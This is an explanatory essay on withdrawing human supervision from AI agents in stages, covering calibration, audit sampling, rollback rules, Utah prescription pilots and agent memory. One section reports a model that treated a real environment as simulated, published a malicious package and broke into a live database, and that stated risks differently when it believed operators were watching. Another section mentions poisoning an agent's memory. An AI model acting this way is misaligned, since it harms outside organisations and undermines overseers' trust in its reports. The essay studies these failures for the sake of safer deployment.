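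Agents built on language models have been much worse judges of themselves. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked each model to estimate the chance that its finished work was correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
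| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the estimates were no better at distinguishing good work from bad. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad work, but the difference could have been due to chance.

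Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara rewarded a small language model for stating a confidence that matched whether it eventually completed a household task in a text-based simulation. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

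This kind of confidence helps choose which claims the clerk should see, once the retailer has set thresholds from past results. It is weak evidence that the agent can work without her, because the errors that matter most are the ones the agent makes confidently.

### Whether good behaviour continues unobserved

A supervisor who concludes that an agent didn't need her has only seen it work while she was there. Every decision to let an agent work alone assumes that it will behave much as it did in trials, although it may have noticed signs that it was being tested. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents shows how badly that assumption can fail.

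In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models gained access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

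Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when Anthropic stated outright that the system it was using was on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that its behaviour was reckless.

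Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The simulated exercise in which Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs came later. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The exercise may therefore overstate the harm the model would do in a situation it treated as real, just as ordinary tests can understate it.

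There is also some direct evidence that being observed affects what a model reports. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the incident to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic describes the effect as small, and it concerns the model's statements, not its actions. It is still a reason not to count an agent's assurances as evidence of readiness.

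An agent's actions can depend on whether it treats their consequences as real, and a practice system full of invented customers may teach the retailer's agent that they are not. The four incidents don't show that agents generally behave well only while someone is watching. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in them and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

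The retailer can test for this by giving the agent 1,000 old claims twice each, once with a note that a clerk will check the decision and once with a note that the payment will go out immediately. It also repeats some claims with the same note, because a language model may give different answers by chance. If the agent approves more doubtful claims under one note than the other, the supervised record is a poor guide to independent work. If the decisions match, the retailer has ruled out a large effect of the note, but the agent may still respond to other signs of a test, such as round prices or customers with no order history. Live claims in a silent trial avoid those signs if the agent has the same instructions, and appears to have the same tools, as when it works alone.

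## Withdrawing supervision in stages

Passing a trial for one kind of action is only weak evidence that an agent can handle others. The retailer should therefore withdraw supervision from the refund agent one kind of action at a time, starting with actions that do little harm when they go wrong and are easy to undo.

| Kind of action | Cost of a mistake | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a claim | An unnecessary email | First |
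| Replacing an item worth less than $50 | The price of a kettle | Second |
| Refunding up to $200 to the original card | Money that is hard to get back | Third |
| Refusing a claim | A customer wrongly out of pocket | Fourth |
| Sending a refund to a new bank account | Money lost to a stranger | Not yet |

Customers who are wrongly refused may not appeal, so the retailer would hear about few of these mistakes. This makes it risky to stop supervising refusals early, even though they cost the retailer nothing at first. The retailer also has to consider what the agent can do with two permissions together. Changing a customer's email address and emailing a gift card are each minor actions, but an agent that can do both can send the gift card to a thief.

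Most of an agent's actions may be suitable for early release from supervision. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That is one in 125, so a long task may well include an irreversible action. The retailer should keep that step under supervision even if it lets the agent do the rest of the task alone.

Each kind of action then goes through three steps. First a clerk approves every action in advance, then the agent acts and she checks everything the same day, and finally she checks only a random sample. The middle step saves her no time, but it lets the retailer see how the agent works without approval while she still checks every case.

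### What an audit can find

*Audit sampling* means checking a random share of an agent's actions after it has taken them. Suppose an agent at a larger refund desk decides 500 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong. An auditor who checks 5% of the claims checks 25 a day. If she never misses an error, she finds the first one after 100 claims on average, which takes about four days. There is a 5% chance that she finds none in the first 12 days.

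In general,

average days until the first error is found = 1 ÷ (N × s × e × c)

where N is the number of cases a day, s is the share checked, e is the error rate and c is the auditor's catch rate. A weak auditor lengthens the wait considerably:

| Catch rate | Average wait | Wrong decisions made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 20 |
| 50% | 8 days | 40 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test with planted commands | 29 days | 147 |

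The number of claims checked matters more than the percentage. The original retailer handles 30,000 claims a year, so a 5% audit covers about four a day. At that rate, even a perfect auditor would need about 24 days to find the first error.

If the retailer has already accepted a 1% error rate, it needs to notice when the rate rises, and a single error is little evidence of that. Suppose the larger desk goes back to approving every claim if the auditor finds ten or more errors in 500 checks, which take 20 days to collect. If the error rate stays at 1%, this happens by chance in about 3% of such periods. If the rate rises to 3%, an auditor who catches every error triggers the rule 93% of the time, but one who catches half of them triggers it only 22% of the time. If the retailer has measured the auditor's catch rate and found that it is half, it could lower the trigger to six errors, which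 would detect the rise 76% of the time with about 4% false alarms.

As in the Supervised phase, it helps to hide the agent's answer until the auditor has decided the claim herself. She should also look at the largest payments and the strangest claims, but count them separately, because they would distort an error rate based on random checks.

### Writing the rollback rules first

*Rollback* returns an agent to an earlier, more supervised phase. As with the standard for the trial, the retailer should write down the conditions for it before releasing anything. Its rules might look like this:

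| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Ten errors in 500 audited claims of one kind | Clerks approve every claim of that kind |
| One payment to a stranger's account | The payment system stops all the agent's payments until a manager has investigated |
| A new model or a new refund policy | Clerks approve the affected claims until the agent has passed a new trial |
| An auditor who catches fewer than half of the planted errors | Someone else takes over the audits, and the retailer releases nothing new |

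Any clerk should be able to start a rollback, but only the person who approved the release should be able to reverse it. The payment system has to enforce the rollback, since an instruction to the agent might fail, as Summer Yue's did.

The retailer also needs people to do the checking. Approving 500 claims a day at a minute each takes more than eight hours. If the retailer has dismissed its clerks by then, it will have to leave customers waiting or ignore its own rule. To avoid this, it could keep a few people in practice and rehearse a rollback once or twice a year.

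The retailer also has to deal with decisions the agent has already made. If its error rate was 3% for 20 days, about 300 of its 10,000 decisions were wrong, and the auditor has seen at most about 15 of them. To find the others, the retailer needs a record of which version of the agent decided each claim and what information it used.

### Staged release in California and Utah

California and Utah have official versions of this procedure. California requires separate permits for testing an autonomous car with a driver, testing it without one, and deploying it commercially. The California DMV announced updated rules in April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

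Utah lets companies test AI services under agreements that suspend enforcement of some state rules for a year. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. A second company, Legion Health, may renew certain psychiatric drugs, on conditions the office describes in a comparison of the two. A third, Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

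| | California, light vehicles | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | A safety driver can take over | A doctor approves every renewal for 250 patients | A doctor approves 250 requests | A doctor approves every prescription for 100 patients |
| Second stage | Testing without a driver | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards for 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews 1,000 requests afterwards | A doctor reviews prescriptions daily for 500 patients |
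| Third stage | Commercial service | Monthly review of 5–10% of renewals | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Condition for advancing | 50,000 miles at each testing stage and a safety case | Number of patients | Over 98% agreement with doctors, then over 99% | Number of patients |

### Driverless cars

Fifty thousand miles of driving provides very little evidence about serious accidents. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate. The mileage requirement can reveal bad driving, but it is too short to show that a competent car is as safe as a human driver.

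The rules therefore rely heavily on the *safety case*, a document in which the company argues from evidence that its vehicle and operations are safe. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Before it allows deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. This lets officials consider evidence that a mileage count would miss, but a company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy them.

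A permit covers only the operation the company described. To make any of seven kinds of change, such as adding days of operation, the company needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage and safety-case requirements. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, speed or location, or keep it off the road in bad weather, so it can respond to a problem in fog without stopping the cars on clear days.

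California had already rolled back a company's permissions under its earlier rules. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, but let it keep its permit to test them with a driver. Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

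Waymo has gone furthest through the stages. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023 and opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024. Tesla was still at the first stage in 2025, when its Bay Area ride service had a person behind the wheel. To sell rides, robotaxi companies need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as a DMV permit.

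### Prescriptions in Utah

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review Doctronic's first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement requires doctors to review renewals only for the first 250 patients across all drug classes. It sorts the permitted drugs into at least nine classes, so the reported version would have covered at least 2,250 prescriptions.

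The difference matters because the 191 permitted drugs carry very different risks. They include vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. With 250 patients, doctors might see only one or two renewals of many drugs. Even if they found no errors, they could conclude only that the overall error rate was probably below about 1.2%, and they would learn almost nothing about the rate for blood thinners. At every stage, the agreement excludes controlled substances and lets patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor.

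The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with its system, but sets no minimum rate. It also does not describe a return to an earlier stage. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and its director can change the safety protocol in writing. Officials could therefore arrange a rollback, but they would have to decide on the conditions while a problem was unfolding.

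Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if it includes cases that either doctor found appropriate. The second review could only raise the rate, because second doctors didn't review cases that the first had approved.

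When the system declined to renew a prescription, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare patients needless delays, but the doctors would not have reviewed the tuned system. It should go through the first stage again, at least for the kinds of cases where its answers changed.

The doctors who produced these figures worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent evaluation. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy from about three months in, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in its reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence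 of benefits. A doctor had to approve every renewal, so these results can't show how safe the system is without that approval.

Seven months after the start, Doctronic was still in the first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of renewals in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, mentions that one drug has come off the permitted list. The retailer would want this kind of narrow rollback, which withdraws permission for one drug without affecting the others. The slides also report that doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

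This last finding complicates Legion's pass marks, which otherwise improve on Doctronic's terms. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's system can disagree with its reviewers at most four times. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass about 44% of the time by luck. But if doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, even an excellent system would probably fail unless its reviewers approved too readily. Legion's cases may be easier to agree on, since its system handles a narrower set of drugs and must refer patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as mania or suicidal thoughts. The state could check this by having two doctors independently review some of the same requests, then take their rate of agreement into account when setting the mark.

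### A chat adviser that can go back to school

*Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (Aviv, Oshrat and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that helps people who answer customers by text chat. The agent's normal operation has three phases and includes rollback. In the apprentice phase, the agent only collects data while experienced operators serve customers and mark the important facts in each conversation. In the novice-adviser phase, it suggests questions and answers to an inexperienced operator and keeps learning. In the expert-adviser phase, it still gives advice but stops learning.

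The operator decides what to send in every phase, so even the expert adviser never reaches the Independent phase. The firm withdraws only the experienced operator. This could be riskier than it sounds, because a beginner who relies on the agent may not recognise bad advice.

If circumstances change, managers can send the agent back to either of the earlier phases to collect new conversations. The experiment, on US student loans, includes an example of such a change. One fact the agent was supposed to help operators explain was that men must register for a possible military draft to qualify for a federal loan. Congress had voted in December 2020 to abolish that requirement. An agent that no longer learned would have kept repeating the old rule until somebody noticed. A firm can't rely on its agent to detect such changes, so someone should have the job of reporting them.

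Aviv and colleagues tested the first two phases but not the expert phase or rollback. Four trained operators produced the apprentice's data in 76 sessions with simulated customers. Twenty-three other operators then worked one session with the agent and one without it. Operators marked the conversations well when they served two customers at once, but with three they had too much to do and marked less and less. The agent's advice got weaker because it depended on those marks. A firm that withdraws people to save money could cause the same problem if those who remain no longer have time to supply the input the agent depends on.

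### What users do without a plan

Claude Code users have withdrawn supervision without anyone setting stages for them. Users with 750 sessions let it run without approvals about twice as often as newcomers, but experienced users also interrupt it more. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a change in how they supervise.

Self-selection could produce much of the same pattern. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users are probably more skilled than average and have more to gain from fewer prompts. People who distrusted the agent may have quit before their 750th session. If so, the average rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if no individual's behavior changed.

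More interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but someone who has switched approvals off has to interrupt, so the same objection would count as a refusal in one case and an interruption in the other. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's breakdown, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help.

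Anthropic could separate learning from self-selection by following the same people from their first session and comparing their behavior on similar tasks over time. To tell whether they supervise better, it would also need to know which mistakes they missed. The published figures support the modest conclusion that many experienced users who give the agent more freedom still intervene.

People also give up control in a different order from the one recommended for the refund agent. For agents built by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Complex work isn't always dangerous, but convenience seems to influence where people stop checking, and a written plan would make them consider the harm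 a mistake could do before they stop.

### Fixed stages or continuous adjustment

Fixed stages are easy to inspect. Anyone can check whether doctors reviewed 250 patients, and a regulator can compare the result with a pass mark. But the 251st case is not inherently safer than the 250th, and the number of cases doesn't show how difficult they were.

Alternatively, the amount of checking can depend on recent results. Factories have done this since the 1940s, using a method devised by the engineer Harold Dodge. For the refund agent, the clerk checks every claim until the agent has handled 100 in a row correctly. She then checks a random one in 20. If she finds an error, she goes back to checking every claim immediately, without waiting for anyone to approve the change.

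If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong and the clerk misses nothing, she checks about 13% of claims in the long run. If the error rate rises to 3%, she checks about 53%. However, the method responds only to errors she finds. If she catches just half the errors at the 3% rate, she checks only about 19% of claims, so a less attentive clerk is allowed to check less. The retailer would still need to plant errors to measure what share she catches, and to set a minimum number of checks that good results can't reduce.

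Continuous adjustment works best for deciding how many ordinary claims to check. It is a poor way to decide whether the agent may start changing bank accounts, because a long run of correct kettle refunds is little evidence that it can do that correctly. The retailer can let software adjust the number of checks within a stage and withdraw permission, but require a named person to approve any new kind of action.

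### Pressure to move on

Doctronic's plan shows that commercial pressure is likely to be strongest at the step from full review to sampling. Under the signed terms, doctors still review every renewal in the second stage, so the company saves little of their time until the third, when they review only 5–10%. That step saves the most time but also loses the most evidence. With 300 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 15, and at a 1% error rate a perfect reviewer would take nearly seven months on average to find the first error.

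The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The company also wants to add more drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Utah then approved other services before Doctronic had reported on its system's work without prior approval. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new trials in October, including Nolla's, that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's slides mention about 40 more proposals.

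Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, warns of this kind of "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She says approval of one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. She considers most of Doctronic's permitted drugs low-risk. Nolla's trial is also cautious in some respects, since its system can choose only from treatments approved in advance and doesn't handle severe acne. But issuing a first prescription is a different kind of action from renewing an old one, so Doctronic's record on renewals is weak evidence for letting an AI do it.

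Withdrawing supervision too slowly can also harm patients. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, says that 125,000 Americans die preventable deaths each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If automated renewals prevented even a small share of those deaths, every unnecessary month of review would do harm. Benefits should therefore be measured early, but Utah left most of those measurements to later stages. When it decides whether to advance, it will know more about the risks than about the benefits.

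Companies under pressure can also meet a numerical target by choosing easy cases. A car company can drive its test miles on quiet roads, and a prescription service can recruit healthy patients who take one common drug. A regulator can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of difficult cases and by choosing the audit sample itself.

Doctors outside the company could provide another check, but in Utah they were involved late. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the trial to be suspended. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. Injured patients can still sue under the agreement, which gives Doctronic a reason to be cautious. But according to TechTarget, Mello has criticized the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors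 hurt someone. A company has less reason to delay the next stage if it is unsure it will have to pay for mistakes.

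## Continuing to learn after supervision ends

In the Independent phase, the refund agent still handles new claims every day, but people rarely tell it when it is wrong. When a clerk checked all 30,000 replies a year and one in 25 was wrong, she could make up to 1,200 corrections a year. At the same error rate, an audit of 5% of claims produces at most 60. The other 28,500 decisions go into the agent's records unreviewed, and about 1,140 of them are wrong.

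Training on those records as they stand would make matters worse. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, explains that a policy trained to copy its own past behaviour learns to repeat its mistakes. The agent needs some sign of which decisions were good.

### The signals that remain

| Signal | Why it is useful | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as whether the customer wrote again | Nearly every claim has one | A bad decision can turn out well by luck, and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out |
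| Complaints | They point to particular mistakes | Customers who gain from a mistake keep quiet |
| Later edits by staff | They contain a better answer | Staff fix what they happen to notice, which may be the wording |
| Audits | A random sample represents all the claims | There are few of them, and the auditor has blind spots |
| Questions the agent asks | The answer comes before any harm | The agent doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong |

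These biases do more damage in a learning agent than in a manager's report, because they change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a month and wrongly pays another 20. Half the customers it wrongly refuses complain, and nobody complains about being paid wrongly, so the agent gets ten complaints a month and learns that it refuses too much. A few months later it wrongly refuses ten claims a month and wrongly pays 35. Its mistakes have risen from 40 to 45 a month, even though complaints have fallen from ten to five.

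Outcomes can also mislead agents that learn from single attempts. An attempt can succeed despite flawed reasoning, or fail because the agent carried out a sound plan badly. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and addresses it by comparing several attempts at the same task. A retailer can't decide a real claim several times, but it can group similar claims and look at their results together.

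The agent can't close the gap just by asking for help, because even apprentice programs that go back to watching an expert in unfamiliar conditions have to detect those conditions first. Audits are the only signal here that doesn't depend on a customer, a colleague or the agent noticing something, so the retailer should keep paying for them after the agent has proved reliable.

### Five years with a calendar apprentice

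*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) is the longest early record of an assistant that learned on the job. It covers about five user-years with CAP, the Calendar Apprentice, at Carnegie Mellon University. A secretary began using CAP in June 1991 to manage a professor's meetings. When she entered a new meeting, CAP suggested details such as its length, place and time. She accepted each suggestion or typed something else, and the finished entry became a training example.

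Every night, CAP learned new rules from the latest 180 meetings, such as a rule predicting that a meeting with a graduate student lasts an hour. It also kept older rules as long as they still predicted well. The 180-meeting limit removed old habits from the training examples, while keeping older rules meant that CAP could retain a good rule about a rare kind of meeting through a few months without such a meeting.

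The professor's habits changed with the academic calendar, so CAP's accuracy fell when a new semester began and recovered as it learned from the new semester's meetings. Some delay is unavoidable with this design. If the professor has 12 meetings a week, the 180-meeting window covers 15 weeks, or about one semester. Four weeks into a new semester, almost three-quarters of the examples still come from the previous one. With a shorter window, CAP would adapt faster but have fewer examples of each kind of meeting.

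CAP gave advice but did not book meetings alone. Its suggestions saved typing but were wrong too often for anyone to let it fill the calendar unchecked. It could keep learning for so long because a person made the final decision on every meeting, which gave it the right answer each time. If CAP had booked meetings itself, the 180 most recent examples it learned from would increasingly have been its own guesses. The five user-years are good evidence that an assistant can follow changing habits while corrections continue, but they don't show what happens when corrections stop.

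### Practice with a reward

A robot can manage with fewer corrections if its results are easy to judge. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a method called Recap to train robot arms to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Recap combines demonstrations, corrections from an operator who takes over during a run, and the robot's own attempts, including failures.

After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. A second model, the *value function*, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success, and it gives situations that lead to failure a very low value. Recap then works out the *advantage* of what the robot did:

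advantage = steps predicted before − steps predicted after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps to finish. The robot takes ten, and the prediction falls to 80. The advantage is +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If it instead spills the ground coffee during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −60.

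Recap labels each recorded action positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage, meaning how much better it went than expected, exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label and can learn from failures without copying them. Actions from an operator's corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the operator is always right.

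Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failures. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and made espresso for 13 hours without a break. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without corrections raised output by 50%. A harder test required the robot to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

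Progress was uneven, though. The box-assembling robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice, and its output doubled only after the second. A factory that installed every update automatically would have had a slower packing line after the first one.

People also had to judge the attempts, reset the equipment and, for some tasks, correct the robot. They had moved from approving actions to judging results, which works for tasks like folding a shirt, where anyone can see whether the robot succeeded. Refunds are harder to judge because a payment to a dishonest customer looks the same on the screen as a payment to an honest one.

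Physical Intelligence followed this with two successors in 2026. One, *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL*, leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small add-on to adjust the model's movements in the most delicate part of a task. The training penalises the add-on for straying far from the large model's choice. With 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours, a robot learned to plug in a network cable in a median of 66 time steps. The large model alone needed 228, and people operating the robot remotely needed 146.

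The other successor is a new general model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it partly on records of earlier models acting on their own, including their failures, labelled for speed, quality and mistakes. On tasks such as making espresso, it matched more specialised models trained by reinforcement learning. The new model thus combines the experience of many robots in one release, which a customer can test before installing. Ordinary practice is still slower and more manual. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the company's partners collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to collect next.

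### Retraining on staff feedback

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which a language model suggested replies to customers' messages. Human support workers, the "agents" of the title, still decided what to send. For each case, the worker saw two suggestions and recorded which was better, whether she used it and why, which of the help documents it was based on were relevant, and what information was missing.

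Forty workers did this for more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 cases a day each alongside their normal work. Airbnb then used their answers to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. An update took weeks, compared with three months under the earlier system, in which people annotated old conversations separately.

| | Before | Retrained on separate annotations | Retrained on live feedback |
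|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score, out of 1 | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Live feedback did best, but the old kind of annotation had already produced more than half of the gain in helpfulness and correctness. The stronger argument for live feedback is speed, because a reply based on last quarter's cancellation policy is wrong even if the annotators did their work well. Timing also affected the quality of workers' notes about missing information. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes made during the case and 63.9% of those made afterwards. Timing hardly affected the quality of the other kinds of feedback.

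Like CAP, this system kept a person involved in decisions, so it never ran short of corrections. The refund agent could use this method only for claims that clerks still decide. The pilot was also short, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that workers could tire of annotating.

### Written memory

An agent can also improve without changing its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It writes down lessons from its work and reads them before later tasks, much as the equity analyst's assistant did with the notes its expert approved, though there may be nobody to approve the new lessons.

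Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested continued learning on 97 banking tasks with simulated customers. The agent attempted every task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, one version of the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. Both versions then wrote a rule for next time. With the model Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with success-or-failure feedback alone and 17.0% with corrections. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

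Correcting the agent helped much more than only telling it whether it was right, which is another reason to keep some experts working. The conditions were favourable, since the feedback was always correct and the same tasks were repeated. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

An agent that keeps rewriting its notes can get worse at tasks it could already do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested agents on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a visual rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. It then studied the correct solutions to those 19 one at a time, rewriting its notes after each. After repeated rounds, it solved only about 54% of them. When it instead wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved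 all 19.

The starting score of 100% may overstate the model's ability, since it had already solved those 19 puzzles. A repeat on 33 puzzles, with ten runs of each condition, is more reliable. The average in that test fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting, which is still a large loss even though the model was studying correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do to its notes:

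| How GPT-5.4 kept its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Each rewrite loses detail, and the next one starts from what is left. The model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which each applied. In a shopping test, one faulty procedure kept an agent clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that procedure improved the agent's success rate.

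More capable models also declined. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to a peak of 80% and then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40%, then down to 18%. Anyone who ended the trial at the peak would have approved a memory that was about to become harmful. Keeping full records avoids most of the damage, but Zhang and colleagues accept that records can't grow for ever and that agents will eventually have to summarise them.

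### How learning goes wrong, and how to notice

A model that trains only on recent cases can lose older skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The retailer may not notice at first, because the skills most at risk are those not used in recent claims. An agent retrained every month through the summer could forget how to handle unwanted gifts, and nobody would find out until January. Mixing old examples with new ones helps. At Airbnb, it made document selection 8% more precise on older cases and 4% more precise on recent ones, compared with training on new data alone.

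A fixed test set shows whether the remedy has worked. The retailer could keep 500 old claims of every kind, including rare ones, out of all training. It then runs the old and new versions of the agent on them, and a clerk reads only the claims on which the answers differ. If 30 answers changed and 22 of them got worse, the retailer should hold the update back, since a harmless update would rarely produce such a lopsided result. When the refund policy changes, someone has to correct the expected answers, or outdated answers will count as correct.

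Forgetting causes new mistakes, whereas training an agent on its own mistaken decisions makes it repeat old ones with more confidence. If it wrongly refuses claims for cracked kettles and few customers appeal, its records fill with refusals that seem to have gone well. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in written memory, where a stored rule shapes the agent's actions and the records of those actions are used to write the next rule. The retailer can detect the problem when the agent's confidence rises from version to version but its error rate in blind audits stays the same. To prevent it, the retailer should record where every training example came from and leave out decisions that neither a person nor a trustworthy outcome has confirmed.

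Agents also come to favour whatever is easiest to measure. Airbnb's researchers saw this when they trained the reply model on suggestions that workers had rated clearly better. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the documents it cited and those an expert would cite fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Workers probably judged a reply's tone and clarity more readily than its sources. When the researchers kept only examples that workers had actually used, the overlap rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. They could see the trade-off because they measured both, and the refund desk likewise needs a second measure that isn't used in training. This could be how often the agent agrees with a clerk who decides random claims without seeing its answer. A steady change in the share of claims the agent pays is also worth investigating, even if customers seem happier.

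Written memory can become unreliable for reasons that have little to do with the model. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons agents wrote after single tasks helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside their proper scope, and that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites attacks in which someone inserts instructions into an agent's memory, or supplies experiences that are individually correct but lead the agent to an overly general rule. For example, a fraudster could make ten small, honest claims without receipts, so that the agent learns not to ask for receipts, and then make a large dishonest claim.

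The quickest check is to run the fixed test with the memory on and then with it off. If the agent does better without the memory, the retailer can stop using it while someone finds the faulty entry. Finding that entry is much easier if the memory is versioned, with each entry linked to its date and the claims it came from, and last month's copy is still available. Before storing a new lesson, the agent can try it on claims just outside the lesson's intended scope. Nothing a customer writes should become a rule until a staff member approves it.

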